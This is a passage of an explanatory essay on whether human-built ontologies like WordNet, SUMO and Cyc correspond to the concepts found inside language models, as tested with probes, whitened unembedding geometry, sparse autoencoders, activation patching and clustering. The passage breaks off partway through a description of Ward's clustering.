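# Do human-built ontologies match the concepts inside language models?

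## The question, the ontologies and the ways to look inside a model

In computer science, an ontology is an explicit list of categories and the relations between them, written by people. One of the best known is WordNet, a database of English that places dog under canine, canine under carnivore, and so on up through mammal to animal. A large language model contains no such list. Engineers train it to predict text, and the training produces a very large set of numbers, which the model uses to compute a new vector for every word it processes. Do those vectors contain something that corresponds to each WordNet category, such as dog, canine or carnivore, arranged in the same order?

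The answer matters outside linguistics because engineers who monitor models for dangerous behaviour often start from a human-written list of concepts and look for those concepts inside the model. If the model sorts things differently, the list has gaps that nobody can find by reading it. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence but disagree about what it means, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they define "correspond" differently in different experiments.

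### Carving at the joints

People in this debate often borrow a phrase from Plato's *Phaedrus*. In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation, Socrates recommends dividing things by classes, "where the natural joints are", and warns against hacking through them like a bad carver. He has just divided madness into a shameful left-handed love and a divine one, so the metaphor was about concepts from the start. Philosophers now apply it to natural kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that follows the structure of nature rather than human interests, with the chemical elements as the usual example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the contrasting example of "footwear under $100", a category that reflects a buyer's budget.

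Philosophers also dispute whether there is only one correct way to divide nature into kinds. One common criterion, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that natural kinds form a hierarchy, so if two kinds overlap, one must contain the other. WordNet's entry for dog breaks this rule. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, part of the documentation of a Python toolkit for language processing, shows canine and domestic animal as the two hypernyms (more general terms) directly above dog. These categories overlap, but neither contains the other, since wolves are canine but not domestic and sheep are domestic but not canine. The philosopher John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" allows such overlaps. It holds that the world supports countless legitimate taxonomies that cut across each other. Ordinary speakers count the calla lily as a lily and botanists leave it out of the lily genus,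 but on Dupré's view both groupings are real.

Whether a category fits the world and whether it fits a language model are separate questions. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2024) uses "category" for a concept in a person's head or in a classification scheme, and "kind" for a grouping in the world. A model's internal features are distinct from both. Phlogiston doesn't exist, but a model trained on histories of chemistry may well represent it. A model may also fail to represent a real natural kind if hardly anyone writes about it. WordNet and a model could even classify every animal the same way and both be wrong about the zoology.

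The two questions are connected in one way. Khalidi presents the realist's argument that categories like "water" and "dog" support prediction because they track clusters of properties that really go together. If so, a person or a network that gets good at prediction might be expected to arrive at those categories. But models learn from text written by people who already had the categories. Agreement between a model and WordNet could therefore come from the structure of the world or from imitation, and the agreement alone does not show which.

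### WordNet

The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton built WordNet as a dictionary for programs to consult. Its unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense, such as "dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris". The most important pointer between noun synsets leads from a synset to its hypernym, a synset with a more general meaning. Miller (1995) explained in *WordNet* that these links form a hierarchy because a noun usually has only one hypernym. Other pointers connect wholes with parts, opposites with each other, and verbs with what they entail. According to openSUSE's *wnstats*, version 3.0 has 155,287 different words and phrases in 117,659 synsets, 82,115 of which are for nouns.

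The word "dog" belongs to eight synsets, including the animal, a frump, a cad, a frankfurter, a pawl (the catch on a ratchet), an andiron and the verb "to chase". Only the animal sense leads up to canine and carnivore. It has fourteen ancestors, counting both routes, and NLTK's list includes mammal, vertebrate, placental, chordate, living thing, physical entity, "whole" and, at the top, "entity". Programs can use the tree to measure distance. Getting from dog to cat takes four is-a links, two up to carnivore and two down. Path similarity is one divided by one more than the number of links, so here it is 0.2. Researchers who compare a model with WordNet often compare such numbers with distances between vectors.

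WordNet has well-known defects as a taxonomy, some of which follow from its purpose. Kaplan and Schubert (2001), in *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet*, pointed out that it resembles the type hierarchies used in artificial intelligence but was not designed to serve as one. In version 1.6, for example, Bach and Beethoven were listed under composer just as songwriter was, as if Bach were a type of composer rather than an individual. Later versions have a separate link for instances. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond complained that WordNet had many errors, that its sense distinctions were too fine in some places and too coarse in others, and that the Princeton database was no longer being updated as English changed. They started a successor, Open English Wordnet, whose 2025 edition moves proper nouns into a separate resource.

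WordNet's upper levels look most like editorial decisions. American Scientist's *The Web of Words* counted eleven nouns with no hypernym, among them entity, event, possession and shape, and asked whether such categories are inherent in the language or invented by lexicographers. In the version that NLTK documents, every noun leads up to the single root "entity". Since WordNet's own editors changed these top categories, a model's failure to reproduce them is much less serious than mixing up dogs and fish.

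### SUMO and Cyc

The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) is an upper ontology, with a core of the most general categories, such as object, process and attribute. The top of Cyc also consists of such categories, as does DOLCE, an ontology of the categories behind language and common sense. SUMO's builders write it in SUO-KIF, a logical language. According to the project's page, Ontology Portal's *Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO)*, it has about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, including those in its specialised ontologies for subjects such as finance, viruses and hotels.

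An axiom is a statement from which a program can draw conclusions. Even the meaning of "subclass" is spelled out in this way in an early SUMO file on Ontology Portal. In ordinary notation the axiom reads:

subclass(A, B) → for all x: instance(x, A) → instance(x, B)

If dog is a subclass of animal and Rex is an instance of dog, a theorem prover can derive that Rex is an animal and then apply any other axioms about animals to Rex.

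Niles and Pease, in *Linking Lexicons and Ontologies*, linked every synset of WordNet 1.6 to at least one SUMO term. A link can mark the synset as equivalent to the SUMO term, narrower than it, or an instance of it. WordNet's "animal" is equivalent to SUMO's Animal. "Christian Science" had no equivalent, so they linked it to the broader ReligiousOrganization, and they marked the Underground Railroad as an instance of Organization. The synset for "dog" is therefore linked to either an equivalent SUMO class or a broader one, and it inherits the axioms of that class and of every class above it.

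WordNet's high-level nouns fit SUMO well, but other mappings were awkward. SUMO had no concept of space, so Niles and Pease used LengthMeasure as the closest term. WordNet separates "organism" from "life" in the collective sense (as in "the oceans teem with life"), but they mapped both to Organism because they considered the difference linguistic, not logical. They had to map the synset for substitution, as when a coach replaces one player with another, to two SUMO terms, Removing and Putting. Even two ontologies that people deliberately wrote in the same language don't match one-to-one, which is relevant when a model's features fail to match an ontology.

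Cyc is the most ambitious of the hand-built resources. According to an undated description, its knowledge base contains tens of thousands of terms, with several dozen hand-entered assertions about each. Some of its categories clearly reflect choices its builders made. For example, Cover Pages' *Upper CYC Ontology flat file* has a category for a duration of a few weeks, which runs from 2 to 10 weeks, and another for abandoning something, which falls under both purposeful action and the loss of user rights.

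OpenCyc classifies things mainly with two relations, which *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology* (Forbus, 2019) explains using the example of a cat. The relation *isa* connects an individual with a collection, so Nero the cat *isa* Cat. The relation *genls* connects a collection with a more general one, so Cat *genls* Animal. A collection can also be a member of another collection. For example, Cat *isa* BiologicalSpecies, which is true of the species but not of Nero, a distinction that WordNet's hypernym link cannot express.

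Cyc also groups assertions that share assumptions into contexts called microtheories, and assertions in different microtheories may contradict each other. Even *genls* statements can vary with the context. Forbus gives the example of a "carbon chauvinist", who would not count an intelligent robot as a person, and someone more liberal, who would. Cyc can hold both taxonomies. One special microtheory is the union of all the others, and it is inconsistent. Cyc's builders spent decades writing down common sense by hand without arriving at one classification that holds everywhere, and it is not obvious why a network trained on many people's text would arrive at one.

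One advantage of a formal ontology is that it can specify which categories are disjoint, meaning that they share no members. In WordNet, dog and cat sit on neighbouring branches, but nothing in the database rules out an animal that is both. WordNet couldn't treat neighbouring branches as exclusive in general, because dog itself sits under two of them. Cyc has a general rule that sibling biological taxa of a certain sort share no members. Dogs and cats fall under such taxa, so Cyc can infer that no dog is a cat without anyone having entered that fact.

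Another gain is the separation of types from roles. A thing belongs to its type for as long as it exists, so a dog can't stop being a dog and still exist. A role can end sooner, as when a student drops out. Ontologists who check taxonomies for this distinction don't allow a role to be placed above a type, because every member of the type would then have to play the role at all times. WordNet lists prey, captive and work animal alongside chordate and larva without marking which are roles. It also places domestic animal directly above dog, which implies that every dog is domestic, though feral dogs are not.

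Axioms let a program draw conclusions that nobody wrote down, and disjointness and roles are special cases of this. Axioms also limit which assertions make sense. For example, Cyc's relation for liking requires an agent as its first argument, so a program can reject the assertion that a rock likes Rex.

### What a model has instead

None of this has an obvious counterpart in a language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. The activation depends on the preceding text (in some models on the following text as well), so "dog" in a sentence about sausages gets a different activation from "dog" in a sentence about kennels. WordNet has eight synsets for "dog", while a model has as many vectors for it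 as there are contexts. Tufa, Beinborn and Vossen, in *A WordNet View on Crosslingual Contextualized Language Models*, cite earlier work by Kawin Ethayarajh that found no finite, discrete set of representations for a word. Researchers have to add or discover any grouping of the vectors into senses.

At the end of the network the model turns its last vector, *h*, into a prediction. Every token *w* in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector *u*(*w*), and the token's score is the dot product *u*(*w*) · *h*, the sum of the products of matching entries. The model converts the scores to probabilities in such a way that differences between scores become ratios of probabilities:

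log [ P(dog) / P(cat) ] = ( *u*(dog) − *u*(cat) ) · *h*

The choice between "cat" and "dog" therefore depends on one direction in the space of vectors, the difference between the two unembeddings. Many researchers suppose that the same holds much more widely, and that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. An activation is then roughly a sum of directions, such as those for animal, plural and French, and the amount along each direction measures how strongly that concept is present. This is an empirical hypothesis, and it may hold for some concepts and fail for others. It also doesn't explain the is-a relation, because nothing in a single direction makes carnivore more general than dog.

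To look for a concept that they already have in mind, researchers use a probe. They collect activations for many words, label each one by hand or from an ontology (carnivore or not), and train a small classifier to recover the label. The simplest sort computes

P(carnivore) = σ( *v* · *x* + *b* )

where *x* is the activation, *v* and *b* are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on words it never met in training, the activations carry information about the category. How well is well enough depends on the comparison. Researchers have set probes against always guessing the most common label, against a probe that gets fixed word vectors with no context, and against one trained on scrambled inputs.

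Tufa and colleagues ran a pilot experiment on 21 names that can belong to a person, a place or an organisation, such as Sirius. They trained a probe to recover which one a sentence meant from the activations of XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model. The probe did best at layer 3, less well at layer 12, the last, and worst at the input layer, where the vector does not yet reflect the context. The experiment was small, but the pattern is what one would expect if the early layers determine which sense applies and the later ones partly overwrite it. Whether a model represents a category can therefore depend on the layer.

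A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing an activation, for instance adding some amount of the direction *v*. They then let the model continue and check whether the output changes as predicted. If *v* stands for animal, adding it should raise the scores of "dog" and "cat" together and leave their ratio roughly unchanged. If the score of "dog" rises sharply and that of "cat" doesn't change, *v* stands for something else.

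Probes and most interventions begin with a category that somebody chose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins without one. It is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to take a model's activations apart and put them back together. In a standard version, with *x* as the activation,

*f* = ReLU( *W*ₑ ( *x* − *b*ₓ ) + *b*ₑ )

*x̂* = *W*ₓ *f* + *b*ₓ

The first line encodes. The matrix *W*ₑ and the offsets *b* are learned, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so *f* is a list of numbers that are zero or positive. Each entry of *f* is a latent. The list is usually many times longer than *x*. The second line decodes: each latent has its own direction, a column of *W*ₓ, and the rebuilt activation *x̂* is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent, plus the offset. Training minimises the loss

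*L* = ‖ *x* − *x̂* ‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

The squared term penalises a bad reconstruction and the sum penalises activity. The researcher picks the constant λ, which sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. The columns of *W*ₓ have to keep a fixed length, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty on activity by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the few largest latents for each token. Both methods train the network to reconstruct each activation from a handful of latents out of thousands, and researchers hope that each latent will mean something.

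People influence the result both before and after training. The researcher first chooses how many latents the dictionary has, which affects how specific they are. A larger dictionary may split a latent into several narrower ones, or leave a general latent inactive where a more specific one is active. After training, somebody reads the passages on which a latent is most active and gives it a name like "dogs" or "legal disclaimers".

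### Four senses of match

With these instruments, a claim that a model "has" WordNet's carnivore can mean four different things:

- Decodable: a probe can recover the category from activations.
- One-to-one: a single feature is active on carnivores and on nothing else.
- Hierarchical: the category has the same place among its neighbours as in the ontology, above canine and below mammal.
- Used: the model relies on the category to produce its output, so that an intervention on it has the predicted effect.

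A category can easily be decodable from a model's activations without being one of the model's own concepts. Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, for how dog-like an animal is, how cat-like it is, and whether it lives in the sea. A probe for carnivore can add the first two numbers and answer yes if the total is above 0.5, even though none of the three numbers stands for carnivore.

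| Animal | Dog-like | Cat-like | Sea-living | Probe's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| lion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| seal | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| cow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| manatee | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe classifies every animal correctly, so carnivore is decodable. But carnivore doesn't match any of the three numbers one-to-one, because none of them is positive for the dog, the lion and the seal alike. The distances don't match the hierarchy either, because the carnivores don't form a branch. The dog is closer to the cow (distance 1) than to the lion (about 1.4), and the seal's nearest neighbour is the manatee.

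Now suppose that the later layers use the dog-like number to score the word "bark" and the cat-like number to score "roar", and that neither number affects "meat". Pushing the cow's activation along the probe's direction raises both numbers. If the model used the category, this should make "meat" more likely after "the cow eats". Instead, it makes the model more likely to predict that the cow barks or roars. The probe formed the category by adding the two numbers together, which the model never does.

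Real cases are messier, and there are other ways for a model to match an ontology in one sense but not another. For example, a latent might be active on exactly the carnivores but have no effect on the output. Tufa and colleagues' experiment on ambiguous names supports a match in the decodable sense but doesn't settle whether there is a match in the other three, which is typical of probing work. Many arguments between researchers set a result in one sense against a result in another.

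Researchers interpret the evidence in three ways. Some think models learn the human taxonomy, because text is full of people's categories and is-a relations, and a network that predicts text well ends up with them in its activations. Others think models form their own categories, shaped by whatever helps prediction, which agree with WordNet or Cyc in some places and group things differently in others. A third group doubts that a model has any single set of categories to compare, since what they find inside it changes with the layer, the context and the method they use.

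## The case that models learn the human taxonomy

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "At the zoo, the children fed the". Dozens of animal names would fit, along with a few other nouns. A model can do well here by raising the scores of all the animal names together, then using the rest of the text to choose between "goat" and "parrot". If the text has mentioned fur, it helps to raise the mammals together too. People who think that models learn the human taxonomy argue that training a model to predict text constantly rewards this kind of sorting, at several levels of generality. They conclude that a network that reads enough text should end up with an is-a hierarchy, even though nobody gave it one.

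Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, formalized this intuition as theorems about vectors and tested them against WordNet. Most later work on the question extends their result or tries to explain it away.

### From a list of words to a vector

Park and colleagues define a category as a set of words. The set for a synset contains every word in that synset or in any synset below it, so "dog" is in the sets for both mammal and animal. They add plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and keep only words that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. On this definition, mammal is below animal because the animal set contains the whole mammal set.

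The definition does not distinguish between word senses. WordNet also lists "dog" as a frankfurter and as a cad, so the same word belongs to the sets for both food and person. Park and colleagues use unembedding vectors, and each token has only one, whatever the context.

The next step is to decide how to measure angles, which is less trivial than it sounds. A token's score is the dot product *u*(*w*) · *h* of its unembedding vector and the model's last vector. If someone doubled the first entry of every *u* and halved the first entry of every *h*, the model would make exactly the same predictions, but the angles between the unembedding vectors would change. Two categories could be perpendicular in one version of the model and not in the other. Park and colleagues settle the matter with a whitening transform:

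*g*(*w*) = *A* ( *u*(*w*) − *ū* )

Here *ū* is the average unembedding vector over the whole vocabulary, and *A* is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors' entries vary together. After the transform, all entries have the same variance and no two are correlated. Multiplying *h* by the inverse of *A* keeps the model's probabilities the same. The choice of transform comes from earlier work in which three of the four researchers argued that concepts a writer can vary independently, such as the sex of a person and the language of the text, should be perpendicular, and that the transform approximates the way of measuring angles that makes them so.

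When Park and colleagues centred the vectors but did not whiten them, the perpendicularity described below disappeared, so the whitening itself may produce it.

The last step turns the word set into a single vector. The obvious candidate is the average *m* of the whitened vectors of the category's words, but individual words scatter widely around it. Park and colleagues use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates groups. They compute

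*d* = *S*⁻¹ *m*

where *S* is the covariance matrix of the category's own words. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the directions in which the members differ from each other, such as whatever separates cats from dogs, and keeps what they share. They then set the length of *d* so that the category's words have an average projection of exactly 1 on the finished vector *v*, where a word's projection is *v* · *g*(*w*) divided by the squared length of *v*. (With as few as 50 words and 2,048 dimensions *S* has no true inverse, so they use a regularised estimate.)

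### What the theorems require

Park and colleagues require that adding a vector for "animal" to the model's last vector make animal words more likely and change nothing else. In particular, it should not change the odds between one animal and another, or between mammals and birds.

If adding a category's vector must leave the relative odds of its members unchanged, every member must project equally on that vector. Adding *v*(animal) changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by *v*(animal) · ( *g*(dog) − *g*(cat) ). For this change to be zero, the two words must have the same dot product with *v*(animal), so by this measure a cat is exactly as much an animal as a dog. By the same argument, all the non-members have equal dot products, and a suitable choice of origin makes these zero. An ordinary probe only needs the members to land on one side of a threshold.

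The other result, about the hierarchy, is that *v*(animal) must be perpendicular to *v*(mammal) − *v*(animal), the step from animal to mammal. That step favours mammals over other animals, and the animal vector must not affect that choice. For the same reason, *v*(animal) must also be perpendicular to the difference between *v*(bird) and *v*(mammal).

For example, in a made-up model with three numbers per vector, *v*(animal) could be (2, 0, 0), *v*(mammal) (2, 3, 0) and *v*(bird) (2, 0, 3). The table shows how much each word's score changes when we add a vector to the model's last vector.

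| Word | Whitened vector | Add *v*(animal) | Add *v*(mammal) | Add the step from animal to mammal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 3, −4/3) | +4 | +13 | +9 |
| eagle | (2, −4/3, 3) | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| lizard | (2, −4/3, −4/3) | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The animal vector raises all three animals by the same amount, so their odds against the oak rise and the odds among them stay the same. The step (0, 3, 0) raises the dog at the expense of the eagle and the lizard. The two vectors are perpendicular, since their dot product is zero. If we tilted the animal vector to (2, 1, 0), it would raise the dog by 7 and the eagle by only about 2.7, so it would represent a mixture of animal and mammal.

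The theorems establish what the geometry must look like if vectors with these properties exist. Park and colleagues do not expect training to produce such vectors exactly. They expect members' projections to scatter around one value and non-members' projections around zero, with a clear gap between them.

In Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, plots of the animal words look much like the toy case. Mammal, bird and fish words gather around the three corners of a triangle, which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 generate the word lists for mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, then checked them by hand. They did not use WordNet's subcategories of animal because they found some of them, such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", unintuitive.

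### The test on WordNet

The main test used WordNet's categories. The researchers kept every noun and verb synset with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. They estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words, then projected the other 30% onto it. For most noun and verb categories, the held-out words landed near 1 and random words near 0, as predicted. Meta's LLaMA 3 8B gave similar results on a somewhat smaller set of nouns.

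The held-out words matter because the words used in the estimate average 1 by construction. As a control, Park and colleagues randomly shuffled the vectors among the words, so that "dog" might get the vector for "Tuesday". The procedure still fit the training words, but the held-out words fell to about 0. The vectors for the real categories must therefore capture something that the words in each category have in common.

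This shows that the categories are decodable, and by a stricter standard than a probe would require. It only partly supports a one-to-one match. A single direction responds to the members of a category and to little else, but the researchers built that direction from the list of members, so the test doesn't show whether the model itself treats it as a unit.

By openSUSE's counts for WordNet 3.0, the test covers about 0.7% of the noun synsets and 2.6% of the verb synsets, or 0.8% of WordNet as a whole. This low coverage is less of a problem than it seems, because the categories that pass the filter are the large, general ones with many words below them. But it still limits the scope of the result. The animal branch keeps only fifteen categories, including domestic animal, mammal, ungulate and carnivore, and has no separate categories for canine or dog. The experiment therefore doesn't test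 whether a model places canine between dog and carnivore.

To test the hierarchy, Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child. The values were close to 0, meaning nearly perpendicular, as predicted. When they replaced the parent with a random category, the values were far from 0. The original result therefore can't be explained by everything being perpendicular to everything else in a space with thousands of dimensions.

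The steps in the shuffled vocabulary were perpendicular too, for an arithmetic reason that has nothing to do with meaning. Suppose a nonsense category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its nonsense parent adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". In a high-dimensional space, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and have about the same squared length, *D*. If we use plain averages, the child's vector is one third of the sum of its three word vectors, and the parent's is one sixth of the sum of all six. The dot product of child and parent is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) × *D* = *D*/6. The dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × (1/36) × *D*, which is also *D*/6. Because the two are equal, the parent is perpendicular to the step between parent and child. They are equal only because the parent's list contains the child's.

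Park and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for every category, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine then fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled vocabulary but stayed near 0 for the real one. This is good evidence for a match in the hierarchical sense, and it answers the most obvious objection. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found the same pattern when they repeated the test on Gemma 2B, though they attribute it to which words tend to appear near each other in text.

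Another check compares whole categories. If the mammal and bird vectors both contain the animal vector, they should be similar (in the toy model their cosine is 4/13, or about 0.31). Park and colleagues found that categories close together in WordNet do tend to have similar vectors in Gemma, and that siblings lose this similarity when the vocabulary is shuffled. They show this with heat maps but don't quantify it. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*. They applied the same method to seven language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and correlated the cosines with WordNet's path similarity, the measure based on counting is-a links. The rank correlations ran from 0.39 to 0.43.

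So WordNet's tree explains some of the arrangement but leaves much of it unexplained. Part of the gap may come from WordNet itself, because its link counts are a crude measure of how related two things are. These correlations also understate how well the models have learned the taxonomy. When Qin and colleagues asked them whether a cat is a feline, and whether it is a vehicle or a fruit, most did well. A model can answer questions about a taxonomy correctly without arranging its vectors in the same pattern.

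The evidence that the model uses these vectors is thinner. Park and colleagues added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the model's last vector. On average, this raised the log odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.13, a factor of about 170 in the odds, and changed the log odds of a reptile word against a mammal word by only −0.06. Two other pairs of contrasts behaved in much the same way. But the standard deviation for reptiles and mammals was 1.22, so the odds between a particular reptile and a particular mammal often changed by a factor of two or more. More importantly, the change in log odds is a dot product between the added vector and the unembedding vectors, so it is the same in every context and can be calculated without running the model on any text. The result shows what would happen if the earlier layers wrote the animal vector into *h*, but not that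 they ever do so.

### The middle layers

That gap is one reason to study earlier layers of the network. Another is that the unembedding vectors cover only single tokens, which leaves out Babe Ruth, the New York Times Company and most species. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examines activations in the middle layers of four models, using hierarchies of places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms.

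Their method approximates a piece of the model's own computation. Given a prompt about Osaka, the model has to get from "Osaka" to "Japan". Sakata and colleagues take the activation *s* for the child at one layer (layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B) and the activation *o* for the parent at a later layer (layer 21), and suppose that what happens in between is roughly linear:

*o* ≈ *W* *s* + *b*

To find *W*, they measure how much each entry of *o* changes when they nudge each entry of *s*, and average the result over eight examples. They learn a separate *W* for each kind of hierarchy and each depth, so the map from city to country differs from the map from country to region. Running the map backwards on the activation for "Japan" gives a vector for what a child of Japan should look like at the earlier layer. To classify a new city, they pick the country whose vector has the largest dot product with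 the city's activation.

The researchers report two scores. Accuracy is the share of children that this procedure assigns to the right parent. Causality is the success rate of an intervention in which they subtract the old parent's vector from the child's activation and add a different parent's. The intervention succeeds if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The training and test items came from different parts of each tree. For places, for example, the researchers learned the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Each cell below gives accuracy, then causality, on items that all four models share.

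| Model | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

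The accuracy scores make a strong case for decodability, but they describe only how a model encodes the parts of the hierarchy it already knows. Sakata and colleagues first excluded every pair that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice quiz, so the scores don't measure how much of the hierarchy the model knows.

The causality scores are lower and vary much more. They are still better evidence that the models use these representations than Park and colleagues' calculation, because the changed activation has to pass through the rest of the network before it affects the output. For organisms in Llama 3.1 8B, the method changed the answer about twice as often as a linear classifier's directions did (0.57 against 0.28, on a larger set of items). Sakata and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 14B, the largest model, may not encode the relevant information linearly. But a low score in the table may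 be due as much to the wording of the prompt as to the model. When they replaced the multiple-choice format with plain sentences of the form "X is a Y", Qwen3 14B's causality for organisms rose from 0.12 to 0.47.

The hierarchy seems to occupy a small part of the available space. The scores peaked when Sakata and colleagues restricted the maps to between 150 and 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120. The dimensions that matter depend on the subject. Maps learned on one kind of hierarchy often still identified the right parents in another, but interventions with them mostly failed, and for some pairs of subjects they almost never worked. So a model probably has no single "is-a" mechanism that it applies to both dolphins and baseball players. But sets of vectors from two different hierarchies were closer in overall shape to each other than to vectors for nouns from film reviews or programming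 questions.

Sakata and colleagues' results support a match in the hierarchical sense for individual links, but they don't show that the links form a tree. From Llama 3.1 8B, their method recovered that a dolphin belongs to Cetacea, the order of whales and dolphins, but then put Cetacea under fish rather than mammal. That chain would be incoherent in WordNet, since whatever is true of fish would have to be true of every cetacean. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method recovered India, followed by Eastern Asia. Each step is learned and scored separately, so nothing in the method makes the steps fit together, and possibly nothing in the model does either.

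The links also stand for different relations. Osaka is a part of Japan, not a kind of Japan, and WordNet has a separate pointer for parts. Babe Ruth is an instance of a baseball player, which Cyc would write with *isa* rather than *genls*. Only the next link, from baseball player to athlete, is hypernymy, like the link from dog to canine. Organisms are the clearest test of hypernymy among the five subjects, and accuracy on them ranged from 0.75 to 0.90.

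### Swapping activations between words

Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, asked whether general and specific concepts take effect at different depths in the network. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The model processed "A round bread with a hole is called bagel" in one run and "The color of a cherry is" in the other. They replaced the activation for "cherry" at some layer with the one for "bagel" and measured how much the score of "brown" rose. If the score rises a lot, the copied activation carried information about bagels and the later layers used it.

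They repeated this at every layer for 892 prompts about animals, food and trees, in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each noun, they computed a weighted average of the positions of the five layers with the largest effects. They then averaged the results over the nouns in each category to get its typical depth, and compared that with the depth of the more general category above it.

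If generality made no difference, the narrower category would come first about half the time. In most combinations of model and subject, it came first in 61% to 78% of cases. The highest figure was 89%, for trees in Gemma 2 9B, and the lowest was 22%, for trees in Llama 2 7B, where the broader category usually came first. The figure for animals in Qwen 2.5 1.5B was 50%. When the researchers patched single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, they found no consistent order.

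This evidence for the taxonomy is rather indirect. The patching shows that the models use information about bagels and turmeric, but the output it measures is a property like colour, not membership in a category. Narrow categories tend to peak in earlier layers, but this does not show that the models link any of them to the right general category. A model could process "bagel" before "bread" and "salmon" before "fish" without linking either pair. Word frequency may also affect the order. Almeida and colleagues could test this in twelve combinations of model and subject, and found a significant association in six.

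### Which taxonomy, and compared with what

Like Park and colleagues, other researchers found WordNet's groupings awkward. Qin and colleagues began with 1,216 nouns and dropped 315, some because their hypernyms were too abstract and some because WordNet classifies them oddly (bubble, for instance, is under ball). Sakata and colleagues arranged their organisms by the Linnaean ranks, but for people and organisations they asked GPT-5 for candidates, because hand-built knowledge bases contain category names that nobody uses. Almeida and colleagues took their nouns from WordNet but had another language model, Grok-3, arrange them, because WordNet puts "yolk" and "repast" directly under food and they wanted something more like "dish".

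These decisions are sensible for a clean experiment, but they weaken the claim that models have learned WordNet's taxonomy in particular. A more defensible claim is that models have learned the familiar parts of human classification, such as mammals and birds, athletes and scientists, and countries and continents. Where a language model helped draw up the hierarchy, a match may also partly reflect similarity between language models.

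The larger problem is that each of these experiments tests only a preset list of categories, so none could have found a category missing from its list. Suppose Gemma also had a vector for things found in a kitchen, covering knives, onions, cats and steam, and relied on it more than on the vector for mammals. Park and colleagues' procedure would never estimate that vector, because no synset has those words beneath it, and the results for all 957 WordNet categories would be the same.

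The controls compare WordNet's categories with random groupings of words, which are easy to beat. A list that sorted animals by habitat, or by how often they appear in children's books, would also group words that have something in common, and its held-out words might well project near 1 too. Nobody in this group of studies tested such a list, so the results show that the human taxonomy is one of the classifications a model's vectors support, but not whether it is the main one.

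## The case that models form categories of their own

To find categories that WordNet leaves out, some researchers first group a model's activations by similarity alone, then compare the groups with WordNet and other human-built schemes. If the model sorts words the way people do, the groups should match familiar categories such as animals, foods and verbs of motion. When a group doesn't match, researchers can read the words in it to see what they have in common.

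Researchers who tried this on models from 2018 and 2019 found that most of the groups made sense to people, but many matched no entry in the standard schemes. They concluded that models form categories of their own. There is fairly good evidence that models draw distinctions that ontologies lack, but the published percentages measure this poorly. Some writers go further and claim that a model may have concepts with no human equivalent, but so far they support this mostly by argument.

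### Sorting BERT's activations

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) ran 250,000 sentences from news stories through BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They discarded function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 word occurrences. The sample had to be small because their grouping method needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors.

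They used Ward's method, which starts with every occurrence in a group of its own and then repeatedly merges two groups. Merging groups *A* and *B* increases the total squared distance between the vectors and the average of their group by

cost(*A*, *B*) = [ *n*ₐ *n*ᵦ / ( *n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ ) ] × ‖ *m*ₐ − *m*ᵦ ‖²

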